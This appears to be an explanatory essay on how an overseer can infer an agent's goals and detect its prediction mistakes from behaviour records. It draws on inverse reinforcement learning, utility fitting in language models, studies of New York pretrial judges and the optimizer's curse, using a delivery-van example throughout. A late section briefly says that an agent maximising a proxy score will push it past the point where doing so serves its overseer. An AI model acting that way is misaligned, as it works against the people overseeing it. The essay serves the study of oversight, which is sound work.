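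The inferred budgets were still plausible. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move. In the language game, the weakest players seemed to use words literally, while stronger ones sometimes thought about how a listener would understand their words.

A budget model would suit an overseer who can see how hard a problem is but not what the agent knows. The office knows how many deliveries the van has, even though it can't see the gauge reading. If the software has a small budget, the office can expect more mistakes on the mornings with thirty deliveries.

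### How much a slightly wrong model matters

All these models are at least a little wrong, and the goals inferred with them may be much more wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in the inferred goals as a distance between 0 and 1. The distance is 0 when the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies the same way, and at 0.5 the two are nearly unrelated.

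If nothing restricts the goals the agent might have, an observer can guarantee very little. If the observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the model assumes, no continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee an error bound below 1. A slight error about the agent's *discount rate* (how much less it values a reward one step later) or about how its actions change the world rules out any guarantee below 0.5. A wrong noise level $\alpha$ doesn't cause this problem, because it only scales all the inferred utilities by the same factor.

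A made-up case shows why the discount rate matters so much. Suppose the fast road also gains the agent 900 points today and loses it 1,000 points tomorrow, and the agent values a point tomorrow at 0.90 of a point today. The two amounts cancel, so they don't affect its choice. An overseer who puts the rate at 0.91 will calculate a net loss of 10 points. To explain why the agent still takes the fast road, the overseer will assume the agent likes the road 10 points more than it does, an error larger than the 6-point gap between a dry fast road and the slow one.

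Few agents have goals like that, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the trouble. The road example has only one unknown, the value of a flood. An agent that switches roads when the flood chance is $p$ must value a flood at 10 − 6/$p$. If the overseer mistakes a switch at 24% for one at 25%, the inferred value is −14 instead of −15, which is a small error. But if the overseer mistakes a switch at 1% for one at 2%, the inferred value is −290 instead of −590. It is therefore far harder to infer how an agent values rare disasters than how it values common setbacks.

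The experimental evidence is a little more encouraging. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues confirmed in 2021 that a wrong model of the agent can cause large errors in the inferred goals, but found that the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues showed that being wrong about the agent's options can be catastrophic. For example, an overseer who doesn't know that a bridge on the slow road has closed would see the van take the fast road in any weather, and might conclude that it prefers flooded roads.

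### Whether AI systems maximise expected utility at all

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent has a utility function, even if it is hard to find. According to a well-known argument, advanced AI systems will behave as though they have one. Suppose an agent prefers the slow road to the fast road, the fast road to a ferry, and the ferry to the slow road, and will give up a point each time it swaps to an option it prefers. Someone could offer it three swaps that return it to its original option with three fewer points. On this argument, a capable system would avoid such exploitation, and it can be sure of doing so only by acting like a maximiser of expected utility.

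The philosopher Adam Bales examines this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and concludes that it fails. The argument seems to prove too little, because an agent could avoid real losses by refusing suspicious trades, or nobody might offer it any. And Armstrong and Mindermann's second absurd explanation shows that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but an overseer can't predict anything from that function without already knowing the behaviour.

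Researchers have also looked for utility functions in language models. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), had models choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether one set of utilities could account for the choices. The fit was good and, according to the summary in *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), improved with model size. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

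*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a single ranking with independent random noise cannot explain how often models choose each option. Under such a ranking, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model tested broke this rule significantly on every dataset. This is compatible with the 94.4%, since a ranking can correctly predict which option usually wins in most pairs and still be wrong about how often it wins.

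The difference would matter for the van. Suppose the agent scores a flood as −20 on half of all mornings and as 0 on the other half. An overseer who fits a single score might choose −10 and predict that the agent always takes the fast road when the chance of flood is 25%, but it would take the slow road half the time.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off between scoring points and something else, and varied how strong the competing consideration was. Its strength had a statistically significant relationship with what the model chose in only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off. Some of this inconsistency may come from forcing the models to choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare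 will look irrational to an observer, because she may choose differently each time.

The standard noisy-choice model fits language models well partly because of how they produce answers. A language model produces text in fragments called tokens, and when it answers with a single token, it turns its internal scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that the noisy-choice model uses. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that the noisy-choice model therefore holds exactly within a fixed prompt. Researchers have to test whether the scores stay the same when someone adds a third option to the prompt.

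A model's stated choices may also give an overseer little information about what it will work for. *do llms have desires*, a LessWrong post, argues that people show what they value by putting effort into getting it, and that a model choosing between two descriptions has no chance to do so. It proposes a test in which the model is told that a certain outcome will follow if it does well on a task. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by using their preferences in this way and found no reliable effect. It also cites work by Yamin and colleagues, who found only moderate coherence in what models reveal through their choices.

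For now, an overseer can reasonably use fitted utilities to predict a language model's answers to questions like those used to fit them, but using them to predict how the model will act as an agent is much riskier.

### Testing the assumed model

An overseer who relies on a model of an agent should check that the model still fits the agent's behavior. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) gives the example of a planner that has to match another player's moves and is sure that the player will go right, left, right, left. If the player instead goes left, right, left, right, the planner will be wrong every time and still believe that it is choosing correctly.

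Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019) presents a test of whether a hypothesised behaviour could have produced the observed actions. The test doesn't need a rival hypothesis, so an overseer can find out that its model is wrong before it has a better one.

An overseer with only a count of trips can still try a simple version. An agent that shares the overseer's goals and has the 80% gauge should take the fast road on about 62 mornings in 100. If each morning were independent, the chance of 80 or more fast-road trips would be less than one in a thousand, and a count that high should make the overseer doubt the model. But floods come in wet spells, so a count of 80 might just mean a dry season. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy raise the same problem with earlier statistical tests, which usually assume that data are independent, a poor assumption when agents interact.

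Passing such a test doesn't prove the model right. An agent that halves every flood chance still picks the right road every time with the 80% gauge, so its count would also be about 62.

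## Telling a mistake from knowledge the overseer lacks

On a wet morning, the office sees the van take the fast road. The software may have misjudged the river, or the gauge may be reading low because the rain fell downstream, and the office would have chosen the same road if it had known that. An overseer can explain away any bad-looking choice by supposing that the agent has unusual goals or knows something the overseer doesn't. The second explanation is more tempting because private information is usually the reason for having an agent.

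However, an overseer with a record of past results can sometimes show that no private information could have justified the agent's choices, even without knowing what the agent saw.

### How people explain a risky choice

Richardson and Jara-Ettinger studied how readily people use this excuse in *You must know something I don't*. They recruited 120 people online and gave them 14 choices between a box that certainly held 3 tokens and a set of 2 to 80 boxes, one of which held 4 tokens and the rest nothing. A random pick from 80 boxes is worth 0.05 tokens on average, so anyone guessing should take the safe box.

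Before choosing a box, two groups saw which one a stranger from an earlier experiment had picked. The stranger always picked from the risky set, and the instructions said that this person either knew what was in each box or was just betting. The risky set grew over the 14 rounds for one group and shrank for the other. A control group chose before seeing the stranger's pick.

The control group took the safe box 92% of the time. The other groups copied the stranger about a third of the time (34% and 31%). They rarely tried a different risky box, so the stranger's choice hadn't simply made them more willing to gamble. When the set of boxes grew, people copied more as the odds got worse. When it started at 80 boxes, they copied from the beginning and showed no clear trend afterwards.

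In a follow-up with 80 people, the stranger switched to the safe box at round 7 or round 11. From then on, participants took the safe box at least 95% of the time.

Copying a pick from 80 boxes makes sense only for someone who is about 75% sure that the stranger knows where the tokens are. The participants had no results to support such confidence, and they might not have thought of inside knowledge if the instructions hadn't suggested it. Contrary to one prediction, the people who saw the worst odds first didn't report becoming suspicious any earlier. Still, an overseer who reasons like these participants will trust an agent most when its choices look worst, even when the agent is broken.

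### A test that doesn't need the gauge reading

The van in the earlier example met a flood on 25% of its fast trips. Those trips were worth 2.5 on average, so taking the slow road on all of them would have gained 1.5 per trip. Could information from the gauge still have justified taking the fast road?

It could not, if the agent values the outcomes as the overseer does. Such an agent takes the fast road only when its reading indicates a flood risk of 20% or less. If it interprets its readings correctly, then over many trips, floods will follow each of the readings on which it takes the fast road at most 20% of the time. The average across all its fast trips therefore can't be 25%. So the agent must have made some fast trips when its readings favoured the slow road. The overseer doesn't know which trips these were, but it knows that switching all of them would have been an improvement.

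The record has to be long enough to rule out bad luck. Suppose every fast trip had exactly a 20% chance of a flood, the most that a sound agent would accept. If the mornings were independent, the van would still have a 37% chance of meeting 5 or more floods in 20 trips, but only about a 5% chance of meeting 50 or more in 200.

The overseer can also test the slow trips if it knows whether the river flooded the fast road on those mornings. If it flooded on fewer than 20% of them, the agent should have taken the fast road on all of them. With the 80% gauge, a sound agent takes the slow road only after a high reading. The river floods on 63% of those mornings, so the agent passes this test easily.

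Once an agent has failed, the overseer can predict that if the river and the software stay the same, next month's fast trips will again be worth about 2.5 each, less than trips on the slow road would be.

Passing the test proves less than failing it. Suppose the agent estimates every flood chance at half its true value. If 60% of its fast trips fall on mornings with a 5% chance of flood and 40% on mornings with a 30% chance, the van meets a flood on 15% of its fast trips. The agent passes, although each trip at 30% is worth 1 instead of 4. The overseer could still catch the error by sorting the trips. If the 30% mornings are the ones after a rainy night, the fast trips on those mornings fail when tested separately. This separate test is fair only if the agent could also tell that it had rained.

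### The general condition

Economists call the condition behind this test *no improving action switches*. *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2015) describes it as the observable mark of an agent that maximises expected utility and revises its beliefs correctly. Caplin and Dean use the same kind of data to study agents that must use resources to get information.

Let $s$ be a state of the world, such as a flooded or a dry road, and let $P(a,s)$ be the share of all occasions on which the agent did $a$ and the state was $s$. For every action $a$ that the agent takes and every alternative $b$,

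$$\sum_s P(a,s)\,U(a,s)\;\ge\;\sum_s P(a,s)\,U(b,s)$$

The left side is what the agent got from $a$, and the right side is what it would have got from $b$ on the same occasions. The formula doesn't include the agent's private information.

If the condition holds for every pair of actions, some private information would make all the agent's choices correct. Imagine an agent that learns nothing each morning except a recommendation, "fast" or "slow". Following the recommendation is best for the agent exactly when no switch from one action to the other would improve its average result. An agent that passes the test could be in this position, so the record alone can't show that it made a mistake.

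The theory can apply even to an agent that sees very little. In a 2011 version, Caplin and Martin include failures of memory, selective attention and simple rules of thumb. Their central assumption is that the agent understands how its perceptions, however limited, relate to the consequences of its options. A van with a fogged camera meets this assumption if its software allows for the fog. But if the river starts to flood more often, even good software may not meet it until it has had time to learn the new rate, and an overseer shouldn't count those early trips as mistakes.

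*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to what the agent chooses to look at. It covers agents with a fixed set of ways to learn, so higher stakes can change where they direct their attention but not how much attention they have. Such an agent's choices fit the theory if and only if no switch of action or attention would improve them.

Suppose the software has time to read only one gauge, either gauge A, which gives false alarms, or gauge B, which misses some floods. Gauge A is better when the van is full and a flood has a utility of −20, and gauge B is better when the van is empty and a flood has a utility of only −5. If the software reads B with a full van and A with an empty one, it will pass the test for actions, because it responds correctly to whatever it reads. But it would gain 0.90 per trip with a full van and 0.45 with an empty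 one by swapping the gauges. The overseer doesn't need to know which gauge the software read, because the software drives into floods only when it reads gauge B.

### What the records leave out

The van is an easy case because the slow road is always worth 4 and anyone can check afterwards whether the fast road flooded. In many other choices, no one finds out what the rejected option would have led to. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have worked. A doctor who decides against a test may never find out whether the patient had a heart attack.

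The results of the accepted cases are a poor substitute for those of the rejected ones. If the employer's reason for rejecting the other applicants was good, they would have done worse than the people who got the job. The overseer may also not know the agent's utility function, which the test above needs because it used the utility of −20 for a flood.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when an observer can find mistakes despite both gaps. He applies the method to judges in New York City, who decide after an arrest whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge has to predict whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released, and nobody can observe this for defendants who are kept in jail.

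In the simplest version, a judge can err by releasing someone who then fails to appear or by detaining someone who would have appeared. The judge should release a defendant when the risk of not appearing is below a threshold, which depends on how bad each error is. The van's 20% threshold is set the same way, by how bad a flooded fast trip is compared with a needless slow one.

In a draft of the paper, Rambachan (2022) proves that an observer who assumes nothing more can excuse almost any pattern of choices. There are two ways to do it:

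- Let the threshold vary with everything on the defendant's record. A judge who releases people with many missed court dates and detains people with none might simply think it worse to detain the former. This works as long as the detained defendants with a given record could be at least as risky as the released ones.
- Put no limit on the missing outcomes. Perhaps every detained defendant would have failed to appear, and the judge could tell.

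To rule out these excuses, the observer needs an assumption about the judge's utility function and some limit on the missing outcomes.

### Finding choices in the wrong order

Rambachan assumes an *exclusion restriction* on the judge's utility. The observer lists the facts that may change how bad the judge considers each error, such as the defendant's age. Every other recorded fact may affect only the judge's estimate of the risk. For example, a history of missed court dates could change only the judge's estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss the next one.

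The same assumption lets the van's overseer find mistakes without knowing how bad a flood is to the agent. Suppose the van sometimes takes the fast road after rainy nights and meets a flood on 35% of those trips. It also sometimes takes the slow road after dry nights, when the fast road floods at most 15% of the time. No single threshold can explain both choices, because the rainy trips imply a threshold of at least 35% and the dry ones imply a threshold of at most 15%. The agent could meet fewer floods, while using the fast road just as often, by taking the slow road on some of those rainy trips and the fast road on an equal number of the dry ones. But if rain also made the deliveries more urgent, the agent could have a good reason to accept more risk after rain, and the argument would fail.

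Rambachan calls such a reversal a misranking. It occurs when, among defendants who are alike in every fact that may affect the judge's utility, the released members of one group fail to appear more often than the detained members of another group possibly could. No allowed utility function or private information can then make the judge's choices fit expected utility theory with accurate beliefs. For the simple utility functions described above, a judge's choices can always be made to fit if there are no misrankings.

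The limits on the missing outcomes come from other judges. A rotation calendar assigns New York's judges to shifts, so within a given courtroom and period, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. An invented example shows how this helps:

1. A lenient judge releases 95 of 100 low-risk defendants, and 4 of them fail to appear. Even if all 5 of the others would have failed too, that makes at most 9 in 100.
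2. A stricter judge, with a similar 100, releases 75, of whom 3 fail to appear. The 25 in jail therefore include at most 6 who would have failed, which is 24%.
3. If 30% of the high-risk defendants whom the stricter judge releases fail to appear, that judge has misranked the two groups.

The calculation allows judges to have different thresholds and to notice different things in court. Rambachan points out that earlier comparisons of judges with algorithms, which pooled the judges' decisions, had to assume that all the judges had the same utility function and equally good private information.

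### What the test found in New York

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) report the full results in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. The data cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. The test uses the 25 judges who heard the most cases. Each heard at least 5,000, and together they heard 243,118.

Grouping defendants who match on every recorded fact would leave only about four cases in each group, too few to compare, even with the full sample of about 569,000 cases heard by 265 judges. Rambachan and Ludwig instead used the decisions of other judges to train a statistical model that predicts the risk of failing to appear, and sorted defendants into ten bands by predicted risk. The model is only moderately accurate. Given one released defendant who failed to appear and one who appeared, it assigns the higher risk to the one who failed to appear about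 69% of the time.

The table shows the share of the 25 judges who failed under different assumptions about what may affect their utility. One or two might fail by luck, so the last column uses a stricter standard, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly failing even one judge.

| Facts that may affect the judge's utility | Failed before correction | Failed after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
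| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The published paper's headline finding, that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, is based on 5 of the city's 25 busiest judges failing the test. The figure is a lower bound because a judge can pass and still make mistakes. The test allows for race and age, so harshness toward Black or younger defendants can't explain the failures, however strong that preference is.

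The published abstract calls the risk "misconduct", but the table's figures are for failure to appear. When Rambachan and Ludwig also counted new arrests, at least 64% of the judges failed. That higher figure is harder to interpret because New York asked judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear. A judge who followed that instruction could easily seem to misjudge the risk of a new arrest.

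The results also depend on the exclusion restriction. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in court but which aren't in the data. Suppose a judge is reluctant to jail parents of young children, and these parents also miss more court dates because they can't find childcare. The judge would seem to underestimate their risk when in fact the judge releases them because of a preference. Trying several lists of facts guards against this error only when the relevant fact is recorded.

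### Judges who react too little to risk

Rambachan also estimates which way the judges' beliefs are wrong. Wherever the data are informative, the judges who failed act as though the safest and the riskiest defendants differ less than they do. For example, if the true risks of failing to appear in two groups are 5% and 50%, the odds are 19 times as high in the riskier group. A judge who acts as though the risks were 10% and 25% treats the odds as only 3 times as high.

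The largest misrankings all involve defendants in the two lowest or two highest bands of predicted risk. Every judge passes when the test is limited to the middle six bands, but this doesn't show that the judges are accurate there. Defendants in those bands have more similar risks, so misrankings are harder to detect.

Reacting too little to information is safer than reacting too much, at least against an adversary. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies an outsider who knows how an agent revises its beliefs but can't see its evidence. Suppose an agent with the 80% gauge believes that a flood is 90% likely after a high reading, when the right figure is 63%. The outsider can offer it a bet that wins 1 point if the river floods and loses 3 if it doesn't. The agent will accept whenever the gauge reads high, and lose about 0.47 points on average. The outsider can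 raise the stakes to make that loss as large as it likes.

This can't happen to an agent that underreacts. If it loses money by wrongly accepting a bet after one reading, it gains at least as much, on average, from the same bet after the other readings. But this only means that it does no worse on average than if it refused every bet, which is a low standard. A judge who underreacts may be impossible to exploit through such bets and still detain many people who would have come to court.

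### Replacing the judges with an algorithm

If some judges misjudge risk, a statistical rule might do better. Rambachan and Ludwig compared the judges' decisions with a rule that releases defendants whose predicted risk is below a threshold. Because the outcomes for detained defendants are uncertain, they compared the worst results that the data plausibly allow under the judges' decisions and under the rule.

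Letting the rule decide every case of the judges who failed the test helped under most assumptions about how bad it is to detain someone who would have appeared. But for policymakers who consider such a detention between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as releasing someone who fails to appear, the rule did no better than the judges and sometimes did worse. Rambachan's draft reports losses of up to 25%.

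Replacing the same judges' decisions only in the two lowest and two highest risk bands was never worse than leaving them alone, and at best improved the result by 20%. The draft says this policy "weakly dominates" the judges' own decisions, meaning it does at least as well under every assumption. The published abstract omits "weakly".

The judges' private information probably explains the difference. In the middle bands, where the test found no misrankings, what a judge notices in court may be worth more than the rule's consistency. Replacing the judges who passed the test could also make things worse. So a judge's predictable mistakes in some cases are not enough to justify replacing the judge in all of them.

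These are calculations about decisions already made, and they assume that everyone follows the rule exactly. New York also changed its bail system substantially in 2019, so the results may not apply to its judges today.

### When a shortcut is the best choice

The tests so far ignore the effort of thinking. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) calls a choice *improvable* if someone with the same information, the same goals and a perfect ability to calculate would choose differently. Every mistake is improvable, but an improvable choice is not a mistake if it follows a shortcut that is the best policy once the effort of thinking is taken into account.

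Suppose the van has a camera pointed at the river instead of a gauge. Analysing the picture would give the software as much information as the 80% gauge does, raising its average from 4 to 5.92. But if the computing this requires takes 2.5 points off that average, the software does better to skip the analysis and take the slow road every day. On most mornings, someone who had analysed the same picture would have chosen the fast road, so the choice is improvable. The software has still made no mistake, because any other policy open to it would have a lower average once the computing is counted.

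The overseer can still help by having the office analyse one picture for ten vans. The effort then falls to 0.25 points per van, and they all gain. Bernheim and colleagues mention the possibility that someone who decides for many people at once can save effort.

The effort of thinking doesn't excuse the software's choices when the van meets floods on 25% of its fast trips. The software could do better without any extra analysis by taking the slow road whenever it would have taken the fast one. The case of the New York judges is less clear. Comparing defendants' records carefully takes time, and a judge with a long list of cases might reasonably skim them. Rambachan says the underreaction may reflect inattention, but he doesn't test for it or measure how much time or effort closer attention would take. His results are good evidence that some judges' choices could be improved, but weaker evidence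 that those choices are mistakes in this narrower sense.

Asking an agent how sure it is may not reveal whether it is making a mistake. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim and colleagues found that low confidence often meant only that the person wasn't sure of being lucky, or thought the options were about equally good. They also compared risky choices with similar tasks without risk, where errors are easy to identify. The two methods gave opposite results for small favourable bets. The comparison suggested that the caution of people who turn them down was improvable, while the confidence reports suggested that a lack of caution was. Checking whether people understood the problem was more reliable, but it missed a substantial share of the choices that were certainly improvable.

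### What an overseer of an AI agent could record

An overseer of an AI agent could often collect better data than Rambachan had. The basic record is what the agent did, what it could have done and how things turned out. The overseer can also keep a copy of every input that reached the agent. Nobody knows exactly what a judge noticed in court, but an overseer can confirm from a log that the software received last night's rainfall, and can then fairly sort the van's trips by rain. The overseer doesn't need to work out what the system "knows" internally, because the tests allow for any private information.

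Sometimes the result of a rejected option is easy to recover. If a coding agent chooses between two fixes for a bug, the overseer can run the other fix on the same tests afterwards. But if software turns down a loan applicant, the overseer can't see whether the applicant would have repaid, just as it can't see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The overseer could randomly assign applications to stricter and more lenient versions of the software, then use the lenient versions' results to put bounds on how many applicants rejected by the strict versions would have repaid, much as Rambachan used lenient judges.

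The lender could also approve some rejected applicants at random and count the defaults. If 4 of 50 default, the true rate among the rejected could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. If the software has been approving another group that defaults 15% of the time, that range is too wide to show that it ranked the two groups wrongly. A sample of 500 with 40 defaults narrows the range to about 6% to 11%, at the cost of 40 bad loans. The narrower range does show the misranking, provided that a default is equally costly in both groups.

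## Errors that come from maximising an estimate or a proxy

The lender in the last example needed hundreds of loans to show that its software ranks applicants wrongly. An overseer can foresee some errors with less information, because they follow from the way the agent chooses. An overseer who knows roughly how many options an agent compares, and how noisy its estimates are, can predict that the option it picks will be worth less than the agent thinks. If the agent maximises a score that leaves out something the overseer values, the overseer can often predict that the agent will eventually raise the score past the point where doing so serves the overseer.

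### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose the van can choose among several routes each morning, and every route is really worth 4 points. The software doesn't know this, so it estimates each route's value from traffic data and takes the route with the highest estimate. The estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 2 points.

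Although any single estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the route ranked first has usually been overestimated. The software's estimate for the route it takes is therefore usually above 4, while the route's actual value is 4. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Their simplest example has two equally good options. Each estimate is independently too high or too low by, say, 1 point, with even odds. The agent picks the option with the higher estimate, so it picks one it overestimates whenever at least one estimate is too high, which happens 75% of the time. On average, it overestimates its pick by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points.

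If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1, the calculation takes three steps:

1. The largest of $n$ independent errors is below $x$ only if all $n$ of them are. If $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one error is below $x$, the chance for the largest is $\Phi(x)^n$.
2. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest error, $n\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi(x)$ is the density of a single error.
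3. The average of the largest error is therefore

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's values for up to ten options, and the same integral gives the values for more than ten. The last column applies these values to the van.

| Number of routes | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | What the best-looking route seems to be worth (true value 4) |
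|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.0 |

The overseer needs only a rough count of the routes. Going from 50 routes to 100 adds only about a quarter of a standard deviation of the noise to the disappointment, so an office that knows the software compares "dozens" of routes can make a decent forecast. The size of the noise matters more, because doubling it doubles the disappointment.

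The direction of the error doesn't depend on the normal distribution, or on the options being equally good. Ben-Haim gives a short proof. Let $V_i$ be the estimate for option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Call the best-looking option $i^*$ and the truly best one $j$. The best-looking option has an estimate at least as high as $j$'s and a true value no higher than $j$'s, so

$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\;\ge\;V_j-\mu_j$$

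The right side averages zero, because the estimates are right on average and the choice of $j$ does not depend on them. The left side, the agent's disappointment, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if another option ever looks better than the truly best one.

The size of the error depends on how much the options differ. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with evenly spaced true values. A simulation error made the figures in the 2006 paper too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. When the options are one standard deviation of noise apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations (originally reported as 0.22), and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are two apart, the disappointment is 0.21 and the agent is right 92% of the time. So an overseer who assumes all the options are equal will predict the direction of the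 error correctly but may overstate its size.

Shared errors also shrink the effect. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field that all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but the error gives no plan an advantage over the others. In the example with two options, perfectly shared errors eliminate the average disappointment.

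### How an agent can avoid it

An agent with sound beliefs would not be predictably wrong in this way, so the van's software must be making a mistake about its own estimates. The estimates are right on average only in the sense that a route worth 4 gets an average estimate of 4. To forecast correctly, the software needs routes with an estimate of 9 to be worth 9 on average, but in the table above they are worth 4.

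Smith and Winkler's cure is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a *prior*, which is what the agent believed about the options before it saw the estimates. Suppose now that the routes do differ, and that their true values are spread around 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the same as the noise. If both are normal, the correct value for a route with estimate $V$ is

$$4+\frac{2^2}{2^2+2^2}\,(V-4)$$

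The fraction is the share of the total variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between routes. Here it is one half, so an estimate of 9 becomes 6.5. Statisticians call this *shrinking* the estimate towards the prior. The noisier the estimates are, the more the agent should shrink them.

With ten such routes, the highest estimate averages 8.35, but the route with that estimate is worth 6.18 on average. An agent that believes the raw estimate therefore gets over 2 points less than it expects, on average. Shrinking the estimates corrects this by lowering the agent's average expectation to 6.18.

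The corrected figure for each route is its average true value given every estimate the agent has. This includes whichever route ranks highest, so the overseer can no longer predict disappointment. To foresee an error, the overseer would have to know something that the agent's prior leaves out.

The adjusted estimates avoid the optimizer's curse if the prior is right, although one commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* objects that they might have the same problem again. Ben-Haim asks where an agent is supposed to get the probabilities, and a wrong prior can bring the problem back. If the software assumes the true values have a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, it shrinks the estimates too little, and its prediction of 7.48 is still too high on average. If it assumes a standard deviation of 1, its prediction of 4.87 is too low on average. An overseer who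 knows more about routes in general than the software does can predict either error.

Software companies have the same problem with A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to randomly selected groups of users. A company launches the versions that did best, so it tends to overestimate how much they will help. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe a method for use at Meta that estimates the prior from data and shrinks each result by an amount that depends on the individual experiment. They report, based on simulations and Meta's own experiments, that it leaves less bias than existing methods, even when the assumptions behind the prior are substantially wrong.

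### When the choice is wrong too

An inflated estimate doesn't have to lead to a worse choice. In the example with ten routes, shrinking every estimate by the same fraction leaves their order unchanged, so the agent that shrinks its estimates takes the same route as the agent that doesn't. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that an optimiser may decide well and still greatly overestimate how good the results will be.

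The best correction depends on what the overseer will use it for. For example, an office needs an accurate forecast to set next year's budget, but it needs the right ranking to choose routes. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction differs among three such aims, one of which is keeping regret low (how much the pick falls short of the best option).

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can lead to a worse result when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's article gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with its number of coins plus an error. The first box is labelled 50 and has no error. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their errors are large, each being the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of their labels is 60. Anyone who picks that box gets 5 fewer coins than the first box holds.

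For the van, the office could predict how often this would happen. Suppose the software has the exact value of one familiar road, which is 5. There are also nine unfamiliar roads, each worth 4, and every morning the software makes a fresh estimate of each with an error of 2 points. There is a 96% chance that at least one of the nine looks better than 5. The software will therefore leave the familiar road on nearly every trip and lose a point each time, unless it learns from the trips. The office can foresee this from the number of unfamiliar roads, how noisy the estimates are, and what such roads are usually worth, without knowing which road the software will take tomorrow.

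Differences in the prior can have the same effect. Suppose the software estimates a mountain route at 7.5 and a valley route at 7, with equal noise, but mountain routes average 2 and valley routes average 4. If the right correction is to move each estimate halfway toward the average for its type, the mountain route's expected value is 4.75 and the valley route's is 5.5. An agent that ignores the difference in averages chooses the mountain route, even though the valley route is better in expectation.

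### The outside view

Correcting these errors requires a prior, and people further from the work sometimes have a better one than the people doing it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned this in the 1970s, when he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take to finish. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman reports that the answers centred on two years and that none was above two and a half.

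Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, about similar teams at the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but by then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used it.

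Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the first forecast the *inside view*, because it came from the plan and the team's own progress, and the second the *outside view*, because it came from what had happened to similar projects. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo attribute overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because it relies on plans and scenarios and neglects the statistics of past cases.

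Fox had all the information behind both forecasts, yet his first guess was about two years, like everyone else's, so the team didn't fail for lack of knowledge. A better-informed forecaster who used all their information would do at least as well as an outsider, but people absorbed in a plan may not use the base rate even when one of them knows it. An outsider who knows little except the base rate is much less likely to leave it out.

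Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's numbers and the result a fluke. He says that the outside view gives only a rough estimate, and only if the project is compared with the right kind of project. The outside view is also meant as a starting point. Someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York should guess the average height of women there, then raise the guess on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team.

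### What the records of large projects show

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has the largest collection of such base rates, covering more than 16,000 projects from dams to Olympic Games. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Gardner, who wrote a book with Flyvbjerg, says that a little under half finished on budget and about 8.5% both on budget and on time.

Flyvbjerg and Bester analysed projects from 1927 to 2013 and found cost overruns and overstated benefits on average in every category, according to Conversable Economist (2021). This pattern changed little over time. ENR's *Study: Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'* gives average overruns from 24% for highways to 85% for dams. Rail projects delivered 34% less benefit than forecast.

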